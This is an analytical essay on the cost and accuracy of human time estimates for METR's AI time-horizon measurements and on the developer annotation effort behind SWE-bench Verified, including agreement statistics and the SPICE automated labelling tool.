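Even so, people's success rates do fall on longer tasks, and an agent's 50% horizon doesn't account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fairer measure would be the length of the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

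The argument rests on a curve fitted to METR's human data. If difficulty kept rising with length as it does in METR's suite, baseliners would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones on this curve. An AI model that succeeded at 50% of such month-long tasks would be far more reliable than the people METR hired, so it would be odd to treat 50% as the point at which the model merely reaches human level.

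The new measure is very sensitive to the human data, however. It is the task length t at which the model's curve crosses the baseliners' curve. If the model has horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and the baseliners have horizon h₂ and slope β₂, then

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂)/(β₁ − β₂)

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and t can become very large. Claude Opus 4.5's slope had roughly caught up with the baseliners', and the follow-up post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The author accepts that METR needs better human baselines and that these horizons depend heavily on the current ones, but thinks stronger baselines would delay the projected date of human-level reliability only from early to late 2026.

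METR says its baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. This is a serious objection to using their success rates to measure human ability. Someone who leaves a 16-hour task for an easier one might well have completed it for better pay, so outperforming that person is little evidence that a model is more capable.

The low success rates are useful for budgeting even if they understate what people can do, because a buyer who copies METR's pay scheme should expect similar results. A curve through 50% at 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours gives a success rate of 29% at eight hours, close to the bottom row of the cost table. At a 22% success rate, a 16-hour task would take 44 paid hours per success if failed attempts ended at eight hours, and 73 if they lasted all 16. At the planning rate, one completion time would cost about $6,400 or $10,500, respectively.

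### Ways to pay for fewer failures

Under hourly pay, the buyer pays in full for every failed attempt. Witkin also objects that hourly pay distorts the times, because baseliners earn more the longer they take. METR's speed bonus counteracts this for some people. On a task with an eight-hour average, an extra hour earns $100, while the fastest person gets a bonus of $800. Wasting an hour therefore loses money on average for anyone whose chance of being fastest would fall by more than 12.5 percentage points. Someone with no chance of being fastest gives up no bonus by working slowly.

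The buyer could instead pay a fixed sum for each success and nothing for failures. This makes the price predictable but not lower. If half of all attempts succeed and every attempt lasts eight hours, a baseliner who wants to earn $100 an hour needs $1,600 per success, the same amount the buyer would have paid in hourly wages. At a 30% success rate, the baseliner would need about $2,670. Most people would want extra pay for the risk of earning nothing, and many would refuse the hardest tasks.

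Paying people by success also gives them a stronger reason to abandon a task that is going badly, or to use a banned AI tool to finish it. This payment scheme makes most sense for tasks that nearly everyone can complete.

A minimum effort rule would discourage people from giving up early. For example, the buyer could pay only those who succeed or work for at least four hours. On the eight-hour task with a 50% success rate, the buyer paid for 10 hours per success when failed attempts lasted two hours. To keep the cost the same, the success rate would have to rise to 67% if failed attempts lasted four hours, and to 80% if they lasted the full eight.

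If the rule doesn't change the success rate, the four-hour minimum adds $290 to the cost of each success and the eight-hour minimum adds $870. The extra spending still provides some information, because knowing that a person needs more than eight hours to finish a task is more informative than knowing they need more than two. The rule is therefore more useful to an evaluator who plans to use survival analysis than to one who will discard the failures. Reviewers would also need to check the recordings for people who stopped working and waited for the minimum time to pass.

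Screening for expertise directly addresses one cause of failure. Suppose applicants do a paid eight-hour sample task and half of them pass, so finding each recruit takes 16 hours of screening. Each recruit then makes four attempts, roughly Witkin's average for HCAST. If screening raises the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 30% to 60%, and failed attempts last the full eight hours, it saves about 32 hours per recruit for the same number of successes, twice the time spent on screening. If failed attempts end after two hours, screening saves only eight hours per recruit and loses money.

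A one-hour sample would take two hours per recruit and save at least that much time in both cases, provided it predicted who would succeed just as well. Stricter screening also shortens the measured times, because more skilled people finish sooner.

The quickest improvement is to ask every baseliner who stops why, and to record whether they gave up, ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer. This takes about a minute per attempt. An evaluator could then count the eight-hour failures as evidence that a task is long, set aside failures caused by a bad match between baseliner and task, and find out whether the pay scheme is causing people to quit.

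## Replacing measured times with estimates

If nobody finishes a task, or the evaluator can't afford enough attempts, someone has to estimate how long it would take a person. METR did this for 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) in its first time-horizon study. The share has more than doubled since then. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the human time for about 66 of the 228 tasks (29%) in METR's January 2026 suite.

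### How much METR now estimates

Long tasks are the least likely to have measured times. The table combines Nguyen and Fithian's share with the counts METR published for its two suites.

| | First suite (2025) | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 169 | 228 |
| With estimated times | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| With estimated times | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

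The suite grew by nearly 60 tasks but gained only about 14 measured times. The number of long tasks with measured times fell from six to five. Nguyen and Fithian's 29% includes tasks with some successful attempts but too few to trust, so the two totals may be based on slightly different rules.

Long tasks matter most when evaluating the newest models. If an agent almost always succeeds at one-hour tasks, running it on more of them reveals little about its 50% horizon. Evaluators need tasks close to the horizon, and for the strongest agents nearly all of those tasks have estimated rather than measured times. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even the expanded suite close to saturated and wanted longer tasks.

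The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November also have estimated times. METR's earlier eight-hour limit on paid time would have ruled out measuring a completion time for a task that takes several days. Their report has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

### What it would cost to time long tasks

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, forecast that collecting two human baseline times for each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

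Two 32-hour attempts at each of 50 tasks take 3,200 hours, which is enough only if every attempt succeeds. In that case, a million dollars is about $313 an hour, more than twice the planning rate of $145. Under METR's 2025 pay terms, the rate would be $200 an hour if two people attempted each task and both succeeded, and the total would be $640,000.

Failed attempts can account for the rest. The table shows four combinations of hourly cost and success rate at which 100 successful baselines cost about a million dollars in total.

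| Cost per hour | Success rate | Length of failed attempts | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $313 | 100% | – | 32 |
| $145 | 46% | 32 hours | 70 |
| $145 | 30% | 16 hours | 69 |
| $145 | 18% | 8 hours | 68 |

The last row is close to what METR's experience would suggest. The curve through its baseliners' success rates gives 16% when extended to 32 hours. At that rate, the fifty tasks would cost about $1.06 million if the people who failed stopped after eight hours, and about $2.8 million if they kept going for all 32. Paying people more to persist might raise the success rate, but a forecast of a million dollars is not exaggerated.

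Baselining on this scale is also slow. At $145 an hour, a million dollars buys about 6,900 hours, or four months of full-time work for ten people. METR found that models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so they might double again by the time the baselines were ready.

Contractors' pay doesn't include the cost of the staff who find them, match them to tasks and check their recordings. A comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the incomplete HCAST and RE-Bench baselines took several researcher-years of effort. The 2,529 hours of baselines in METR's first study equal about 15 months of full-time work. If "several" means at least three, organising the baselines took more than twice as much labour as the timed attempts.

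In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the first study wished that METR had baselines for every task. But they expected METR to adopt a different framework for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) before that happened.

### Quality-assurance runs and expert guesses

When METR lacks reliable human times for a task, it uses the completion time from a quality-assurance run, which is a trial that shows the task is possible, or asks an expert for an estimate. Using the trial's time costs nothing extra, because METR has to run the trial anyway.

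But a quality-assurance run usually gives only one person's time. By ErnestScribbler's figures, a person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of about 2.3, so a task with a true average of ten hours could easily take one tester 4.3 hours and another 23.

More successes reduce this error slowly, to a typical factor of 1.8 with two and 1.5 with four. If an expert can usually guess within a factor of two, the guess is about as accurate for a single task as one timed success, and it costs far less. An hour of an expert's time for each of the fifty 32-hour tasks would cost about $7,250 at the planning rate, less than 1% of the million-dollar forecast.

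The comparison is less favourable to expert estimates across a whole suite. Differences between baseliners largely cancel out over fifty tasks, because some are fast and others slow. If one expert estimates all fifty and tends to forget about debugging, all fifty estimates will be too short, and having the same expert estimate more tasks won't correct the error.

The expert also has to know whose time to estimate. METR says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its baseliners. It considers consistency most important. If an expert from a lab estimates their own time for the long tasks, but the short tasks were timed with contractors, the long tasks will look too short by comparison.

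### Paying a playtester

An evaluator can also ask the task's author to supply a time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task for which the contributor had to recruit and manage a playtester, a person who tries out a new task. METR paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. None of METR's baseliners completed the task, so those hours became the main basis for METR's estimate.

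The contributor is confident that both of them were honest, but still objects to the incentive. An author who wanted more money could exaggerate the hours, choose a slow playtester, or not discourage one from being thorough. METR's own baseliners are at least partly encouraged to be fast instead, because the fastest one gets a bonus.

The estimates for this task are also inconsistent. METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. If both versions actually take the same time, at least one estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.34 or more. If the hard version takes longer, as its name suggests, the minimum error is larger.

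Given these estimates, the time-horizon formula wrongly predicts that an agent is more likely to solve the hard version than the easy one. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope as in the CUDA example, the predicted chances are 54% and 41%. If the agent solves only the easy version, it appears to have passed the longer task and failed the shorter one, which makes its fitted curve too flat.

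One remedy is to pay the author a fixed price for the task and have the evaluator hire the playtester. The evaluator could then record the playtester's screen, as it does with baseliners. This would still be much cheaper than baselining, because a single success on a 32-hour task costs $4,640 at the planning rate, compared with about $20,000 per task in the million-dollar forecast. Listing versions of the same task side by side would also help reviewers notice when an easier version has a longer estimated time.

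### Asking people who have already done the work

Some work is so long and open-ended that no evaluator would pay to have it repeated. In 2026, METR studied such a case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, the volunteers had made 82 documented improvements since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

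METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about how long their improvements had taken. It also had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or $2,400 at an assumed $150 an hour, which The Decoder rounds to about $2,500. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

Interviews have the advantage of including failed attempts, which METR's usual human times leave out. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and the 16 hours include that time.

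However, people may misremember how they spent evenings and weekends two years ago. The most active contributors are also probably among the most efficient, and a volunteer who tried for a month and improved nothing would not appear in the list of 82 improvements. The AI model's agreement is only mildly reassuring because its figures were also estimates.

Judging by the published totals, the figure of 16 hours per 1% gain probably doesn't apply to the whole project. The volunteers made training 33 times faster, which is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, those gains would have taken 5,600 hours and cost $840,000, but The Decoder reports an estimated value of $250,000 for all the human effort. The most likely explanation is that early gains took much less time than later ones. If so, the time per gain depends heavily on which part of the project is measured.

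METR needed the estimate to calculate an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The highest horizon was $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speedrun by about 1.5%, which would cost $3,600 in human work at the estimated 16 hours per 1%. If the contributors overestimated their hours by a factor of two, the same improvement would take eight hours per 1% and cost $1,800.

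### How accurate are the labels on SWE-bench Verified?

Each issue in SWE-bench Verified has a label for how long it should take to fix, which developers estimated by reading the issue rather than fixing it. METR timed baseliners on six of these issues, which provides a small test of the labels. The two issues labelled one to four hours took about as long as predicted, but the four labelled under 15 minutes took a geometric mean of 33 minutes.

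The developers may have judged the work itself quite well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that the labels leave out the time needed to learn the codebase, which matters most on short tasks. The labels therefore rise more steeply than METR's measurements across the same issues. METR suspects this is partly why progress looked faster on SWE-bench Verified than on its own tasks.

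The six issues give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The labels rise eightfold, from 15 minutes to two hours (the middle of the longer band on a logarithmic scale), but the baseliners' times rose only about 4.5-fold, from 33 minutes to around two and a half hours. An agent whose horizon grew 4.5-fold in baseliners' time would therefore seem to have improved eightfold when measured by the labels. A true doubling time of seven months, the figure METR first measured on its own tasks, would look like about five months.

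However, fifteen minutes is the upper limit of the shortest band. If the developers typically had five minutes in mind, the labels rise 24-fold, and the same seven-month doubling time would appear to be a little over three months. So the labels could make progress seem twice as fast as it is, even if the developers judged every fix correctly.

Adding about 35 minutes to each label would remove most of the error. A ten-minute fix would become 45 minutes, close to the arithmetic mean of 46 for the four short issues, and a two-hour fix would become two hours and 35 minutes. Six issues are too few to establish the right addition, which also depends on the codebase. On METR's own repository, contractors needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers.

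### Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty

Even a perfect estimate of human time may poorly predict whether an agent will succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups the company's internal research tasks by estimated human hours. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

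In October, the two groups were 11 percentage points apart. The differences between kinds of work were much larger. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For these tasks, the kind of work is a better predictor of an agent's success than whether the task takes three hours or six.

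The rise from March to October is more convincing than the level in either month. If OpenAI judged hours the same way both times, a consistent error would affect both months equally. That error would matter a great deal in a comparison of OpenAI's four-hour tasks with METR's.

The same problem affects MirrorCode, a coding benchmark with tasks rated at weeks of human work. METR has speculated that agents do better on it than on the time-horizon suite because its tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, or because AI companies train models on similar tasks. An agent that completes one of these tasks may still fail at much shorter work with vaguer goals.

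METR has also used estimates to extend time horizons beyond its own tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) combined existing benchmark results with human times. People had attempted every task in some of the benchmarks, but others had only approximate annotations. Where METR knew how often people succeeded, it treated a low success rate as a sign of a harder task, which its original method did not do. It warned of large errors where it lacked separate results for easier and harder groups of tasks. On video understanding, as Nguyen and Fithian recount, human time had little correlation with AI success, so more accurate times would not have made it a useful measure there.

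### Measuring progress without human times

Evaluators who only want to compare agents with each other don't need human times. They can use item-response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the methods are applied to agents, a task counts as hard if almost every agent fails it, including those that do well on other tasks, regardless of how long it takes people.

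Nguyen and Fithian applied this approach to 26 AI models and METR's 228 tasks. They used human times as evidence of each task's difficulty but let the models' results override them. After rescaling, the models' ability scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons, so METR's trend is unlikely to be due only to poor human times.

Ability scores have no natural unit, though. They can show that one model is well ahead of another but not that it can do a day's work. To convert the scores into hours, the evaluator still needs human times, which have to be accurate for tasks near the model's level of ability.

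The relationship between task time and difficulty is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI models, so a model needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They think it will be hard to extend the benchmark past its current limit of about 30 hours, and warn that the relationship could change again on longer tasks. If those tasks have only estimated times, nobody will be able to tell whether such a change is real or comes from the estimates.

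### When an estimate is good enough

A bad estimate does little harm if the task is far beyond the agent. Suppose METR records a task as 32 hours when it really takes 16. With the slope from the CUDA example, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Agent's 50% horizon | If the task takes 16 hours | If it takes 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (GPT-4) | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 110 minutes (o3) | 13% | 8% |
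| 12 hours | 44% | 30% |

GPT-4 will almost certainly fail either way, so the error hardly affects its fitted curve. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, the error changes the prediction by 14 percentage points. If METR has made the same mistake on most of its long tasks, its estimate of the agent's horizon will be substantially too high.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is the main reanalysis that leaves out estimated tasks. It repeats METR's first study using only tasks with measured times. The forecast barely changed, which surprised the contributor. With or without the estimated tasks, the long-run trend pointed to AI models completing month-long tasks before 2030, and the trend since GPT-4o pointed to 2028. The contributor suggests that METR may have been good at removing bias from its estimates, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that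 no model completed them.

The second explanation has become less relevant. In the first study, most models had horizons of about an hour or less, but the strongest models can now complete many of the long tasks. The contributor warned that measured times are probably too short and estimated times may be too long, which would make progress look faster than it is once models started to succeed at both kinds of task.

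METR's January revision showed faster progress, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. Overestimated task times could have contributed to the 55% increase in GPT-5's horizon, but they can't explain why the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, because those models would fail an all-day task whether it took people 10 hours or 20.

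METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling tasks, groups of related tasks and runs. It treats every human time as exact, so the intervals don't reflect errors in those times. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Adding another 26 long tasks with estimated times would probably narrow the interval further, even if every estimate were twice as long as it should be.

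Analysis choices add to the uncertainty for the same models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. This is small compared with the factor of 2.3 from a systematic error in human times.

Estimates are good enough for tracking a trend on a fixed set of tasks or telling a one-hour task from a thirty-hour one, but not for a rule that takes effect at a particular time horizon. If a company promised stricter safeguards once a model reached 40 hours, an error of a factor of 2.3 could put a model measured at 40 hours anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

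An evaluator who needs the absolute figure can time some of the tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Getting two successes on each of ten tasks, picked at random from the fifty 32-hour tasks, would cost about $200,000, compared with $1 million for all fifty. If an expert's guesses are typically off by a factor of two, and the average of two successes by a factor of 1.8, ten tasks are enough to measure the expert's overall bias to within about a third. The evaluator can then divide the other forty estimates by that bias. Random selection matters because a correction based only on tasks that people are likely to finish may be wrong for the hard ones.

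## Checking the tasks and tests: the developer effort behind SWE-bench Verified

An accurate human time is of little use if a task's tests reject correct work, so the tests need checking too. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers annotate samples from the SWE-bench benchmark, each consisting of one issue and the tests that score solutions to it. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 samples in which the developers had found no serious fault.

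### How the campaign worked

Every sample comes from an issue that a real project has already resolved. The developer who resolved it supplied a fix and new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. An agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. It succeeds if its fix passes the new tests and doesn't break the older ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists three ways this can go wrong. The issue may be too vague, the tests may require something not described in the issue, or the computing environment may make the tests fail whatever the agent does. New scoring software dealt with the faulty environments, but finding vague issues and unfair tests required human judgement.

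OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 samples carefully enough to use them as an entry test. Applicants had to pass the test and received detailed feedback while they trained. The 93 developers who took part knew Python but weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase.

Annotators labelled 1,699 samples picked at random by OpenAI. For each sample, according to OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the annotator opened the original pull request and looked through the relevant code. They then read the issue, but not the discussion below it, because an agent wouldn't see that. They rated the issue from 0 (clear) to 3 (almost impossible to understand).

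Next they studied the official fix and its tests, and rated the tests from 0 (any correct solution would pass) to 3 (the tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else). They had to justify both ratings in writing. Finally, they estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other serious fault and said how confident they were.

Three developers labelled each sample separately, and OpenAI kept the worst label on each scale. It discarded any sample with a 2 or 3 on either scale, or with any other serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the samples. Annotators had flagged 38.3% for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, so at least 31% were flagged for both. From the remaining 539 or so, OpenAI kept as many as it could with an estimated fix time of over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

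With the best open-source agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the cleaned one. The cleaned set has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the annotators had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

OpenAI mainly asked the annotators whether the tests would reject correct solutions. It didn't ask them to rate how easily a wrong solution could pass, though they could mention this under other faults. The annotations are therefore of limited help in judging whether an agent's passing score is genuine.

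### What an annotator has to notice

One of the discarded samples comes from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a function for processing text accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it and always uses the value False. In the issue, the user points to the relevant lines and ends by asking whether they have missed something.

An annotator first has to notice that the issue doesn't specify what should change. A developer could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, or decide that the behaviour was intended and explain it in the documentation. OpenAI uses this issue in its instructions as the example of a rating of 2.

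The test is worse and gets a 3 in the instructions. The project's developers had decided to phase out the setting, so the test checks that the function shows a warning when someone uses it. An agent that made the setting work perfectly would fail. The warning has to say that the setting is unused, that it has been deprecated since version 0.22 and that support for it will end in 0.24. The developers agreed on this wording in a discussion that the agent can't see.

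To find this fault, the annotator has to read the test line by line and check whether the issue mentions each thing the test requires. They also have to imagine sensible fixes other than the official one, whereas a person solving the issue needs to think of only one fix.

### Where the 2,265 hours come from

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the hours or cost of this work. *SPICE*, a paper from outside OpenAI about automating this kind of annotation, estimates that it took 2,265.3 hours and cost over $170,000. Both figures appear in the first version (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, July 2025) and are repeated in the later one (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025).

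Each of the 1,699 samples got three labels, or 5,097 in total, so the estimate comes to about 27 minutes per label and $75 an hour. Divided among the tasks OpenAI kept, the total is 4.5 hours and $340 per task. Most of that time and money went to samples OpenAI didn't keep, because the developers labeled 3.4 samples for every one in the final set.

The 2,265.3 hours are an estimate, not recorded time. In the paper's section on costs, Bhatia and colleagues assumed that three annotators and a moderator who settled disagreements each spent 20 minutes on every sample, which comes to 80 minutes for each of the 1,699 samples. They based the $75 on pay data for senior engineers on Upwork, a freelancing site.

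Both parts of the 80 minutes are doubtful. The researchers attribute the 20 minutes to OpenAI's announcement, which doesn't contain that figure. It doesn't mention a moderator either, and a rule that always keeps the worst label doesn't need one. The "27 minutes per label" is an assumed 20 minutes plus a third of the time assumed for a moderator. Without the moderator, the same assumptions give 1,699 hours and about $127,000.

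The researchers allow for an error of only 10% in the time and 10% in the pay. This is much too narrow, since their annotators took 20 to 40 minutes per sample.

### A second campaign

Before building their tool, Bhatia and colleagues tried to repeat OpenAI's procedure on 840 samples from SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks. Seven software engineering researchers did the work, all with at least three years of professional development experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels, met daily to settle unclear cases, and had AI-written guides to each codebase.

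Two people labelled each sample. The work took seven weeks and about 882 hours, or 31.5 minutes per label. An annotator who moved to a new project often needed up to two hours to learn it.

These hours are better evidence than the assumed 20 minutes, but they may not be exact records either. Two labels for each of 840 samples, at 30 minutes per label (the middle of the reported range), take exactly 840 hours. That leaves 42 hours of the total, enough for seven people to learn three new projects each at two hours per project. The researchers don't break down the total, so the match may be a coincidence.

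The table applies different labelling times to OpenAI's 1,699 samples, at $75 an hour.

| Assumption | Total hours | Total cost | Hours per retained task | Cost per retained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per label | 1,699 | $127,000 | 3.4 | $255 |
| 20 minutes per label, plus a moderator | 2,265 | $170,000 | 4.5 | $340 |
| 31.5 minutes per label | 2,676 | $201,000 | 5.4 | $401 |
| 40 minutes per label | 3,398 | $255,000 | 6.8 | $510 |

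The published estimate falls within this range, so it is reasonable even though the argument for it is weak. The hourly pay is at least as uncertain as the number of hours. At $145 an hour, which seems a sensible rate for baseliners, 2,265 hours would cost $328,000, or $657 per retained task.

None of these totals includes the entry test, the feedback or the time spent learning codebases. OpenAI's developers produced about 55 labels each on average, which takes about 18 hours at 20 minutes per label. If learning a project took two hours, each project added about 11% to a developer's time. An evaluator can save money by giving each annotator as few projects as possible.

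The SPICE annotators also reported burnout, which the researchers blame on how mentally demanding and unrewarding the work was. Long hours were probably not the cause, since the annotators averaged only about 18 hours of annotation a week each. A budget that assumes people can annotate for 40 hours a week is probably too optimistic.

### Labelling took longer than fixing

For most tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the three labels together took longer than annotators expected the fix to take. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that annotators expected 39% of the fixes to take under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Three labels take an hour at 20 minutes each, or more than an hour and a half at 31.5 minutes each.

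The estimated fix times are too short for someone new to the codebase. METR's baseliners averaged 33 minutes on issues from the band with the shortest estimates, but even that is only about as long as a single label took in the SPICE campaign.

For tasks this short, an evaluator could pay someone to attempt the fix without seeing the tests. A sensible fix that fails is a concrete example of what may be wrong with the tests, and the attempt also gives some evidence of how long the task takes. This becomes expensive on longer tasks. At the baseliners' rate, one eight-hour attempt costs $1,160, while three half-hour labels cost about $220. Labeling would probably take longer on such a task too, but reading a finished solution should still take far less time than writing one.

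### How often annotators agree

When two annotators disagree about a sample, at least one of them is wrong or the question has no clear answer. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples they label the same way, but it can be misleading. If each annotator approved a random 95% of samples without reading them, they would still agree on about 90%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

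α = 1 − D/E

where D is how often annotators actually disagree and E is how often they would disagree by chance, given how common each label is. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels.

Suppose 40% of labels are "discard" and 60% are "keep". Two labels picked at random differ 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. If the annotators disagree on 36% of samples, alpha is 1 − 0.36/0.48 = 0.25, even though they agree on 64%. For alpha to reach 0.67, they could disagree on no more than 16%.

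Bhatia and colleagues calculated alpha from OpenAI's published labels, counting ratings of 0 and 1 as "keep" and 2 and 3 as "discard". They got 0.41 for the tests. For the clarity of the issues, they report 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. The weekly alphas for their own annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issues and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests, so in at least one week the annotators agreed about the tests no more than chance would predict.

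Because the ratings are merged, the annotators in these cases disagreed about whether to use the sample at all, not just about whether it deserved a 0 or a 1.

The team disagreed about tests partly because they didn't know the code. Agreement was highest in the first week, when many samples came from a project the team had already discussed at length. It was lowest in the fourth, when they worked on SQLGlot, a tool for translating database queries, which they didn't know well enough to judge. However, the first week covered only 25 samples, so its high agreement may be partly due to luck.

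The researchers conclude that large-scale annotation is impractical without people who contribute to each project. Contributors would not need to spend hours learning the code, but they would still sometimes disagree, just as METR's maintainers rejected some changes that their own projects had already accepted.

### Keeping the worst of three labels

When annotators disagreed about a sample, OpenAI used the most critical annotator's judgment. This rule can discard many good samples, because all three annotators must approve a sample for it to be kept. If each annotator wrongly flags 10% of good samples, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three approve a good sample is 0.9³, or about 73%. The rule would then discard about 27% of good samples.

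In return, few faulty samples survive. The table compares three rules, assuming that each annotator also misses 30% of faulty samples.

| Rule | Good samples discarded | Faulty samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 10% | 30% |
| Majority of three labels | 3% | 22% |
| Worst of three labels | 27% | 3% |

OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably too strict. This mattered little, because it had 1,699 samples to fill 500 places and could have labelled more. An evaluator who has spent thousands of dollars on creating and timing each task can't afford to throw away a quarter of the good ones. It makes more sense to recheck a flagged task and repair it if necessary. In its January 2026 revision, METR repaired far more tasks than it removed.

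The worst-label rule also makes many of the labels unnecessary. Once one annotator has given a sample a 2 or a 3, it is discarded whatever the other labels are. If OpenAI had asked for one label at a time and stopped at the first 2 or 3, it would have discarded the same samples with 28% fewer labels if annotators flag samples independently, and 46% fewer if they always agree. At 20 minutes per label, this would have saved between about 480 and 780 hours.

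Stopping early on every sample would make it impossible to measure how often annotators agree. A sensible compromise is to collect all three labels for the first hundred or so samples and stop early on the rest.

### Having language models do the labelling

After seven weeks of manual annotation, Bhatia and colleagues built SPICE, a program that uses language models to do the same job. One part rates the issue. Another gives the model a map of the codebase, the official fix and the tests, and asks it to rate the tests. SPICE repeats each rating three times and takes the majority.

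Oliva and colleagues estimate that SPICE can label 1,000 samples for $5.10, compared with $100,000 for people. Elsewhere in the later version, they give an upper limit of $0.51 per sample, which would be $510 per 1,000. The hundredfold difference hardly affects the comparison, since both sums are tiny next to the cost of human labels.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. The researchers say that SPICE identifies unsolvable samples with 67% accuracy. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of its samples, so a program that rejected every sample would have matched OpenAI's decisions slightly more often. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers tested SPICE on only 110 samples and compared its labels with the majority of OpenAI's annotators rather than the most critical one. Even so, 67% accuracy is too low for SPICE to replace human annotators.

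SPICE is much better at judging issues than tests. With the best model for each, it matched the human majority on 87.3% of issues and 68.5% of tests. When the researchers checked 48 samples by hand, they agreed with it on 93.5% of issues but only 60% of tests. It tended to be too strict, rejecting simple but adequate tests. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI's annotators flagged samples for unfair tests more often than for any other reason.

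Disagreement among SPICE's three attempts suggests that its verdict may be wrong. The alpha among the attempts was 0.45 where the researchers agreed with its verdict on the tests and −0.06 where they disagreed. An evaluator could accept the verdict when all three attempts match and pay people to check the rest. The researchers also found that reading SPICE's explanation helped them spot its mistakes quickly, so SPICE may save time even when its verdict is wrong.

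### OpenAI's second review

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

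They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining seven had other problems.

One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent solves the problem with a function called anything else, the tests crash. OpenAI told annotators in 2024 to look out for tests that depend on a new function name, but this task still passed the screening.

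The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. This is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Their tests can be passed, but they may also accept wrong solutions.

So many faults are hard to explain if the three annotators made independent mistakes. Suppose half of the original 1,699 samples were faulty, and 16.4% of the 539 that passed were faulty too. Then about 10% of the faulty samples got past all three annotators. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator would have had to miss 47% of the faulty samples. More likely, some faults are so subtle that nearly everyone misses them, in which case a fourth or fifth annotator working in the same way would have added less than the formula suggests.

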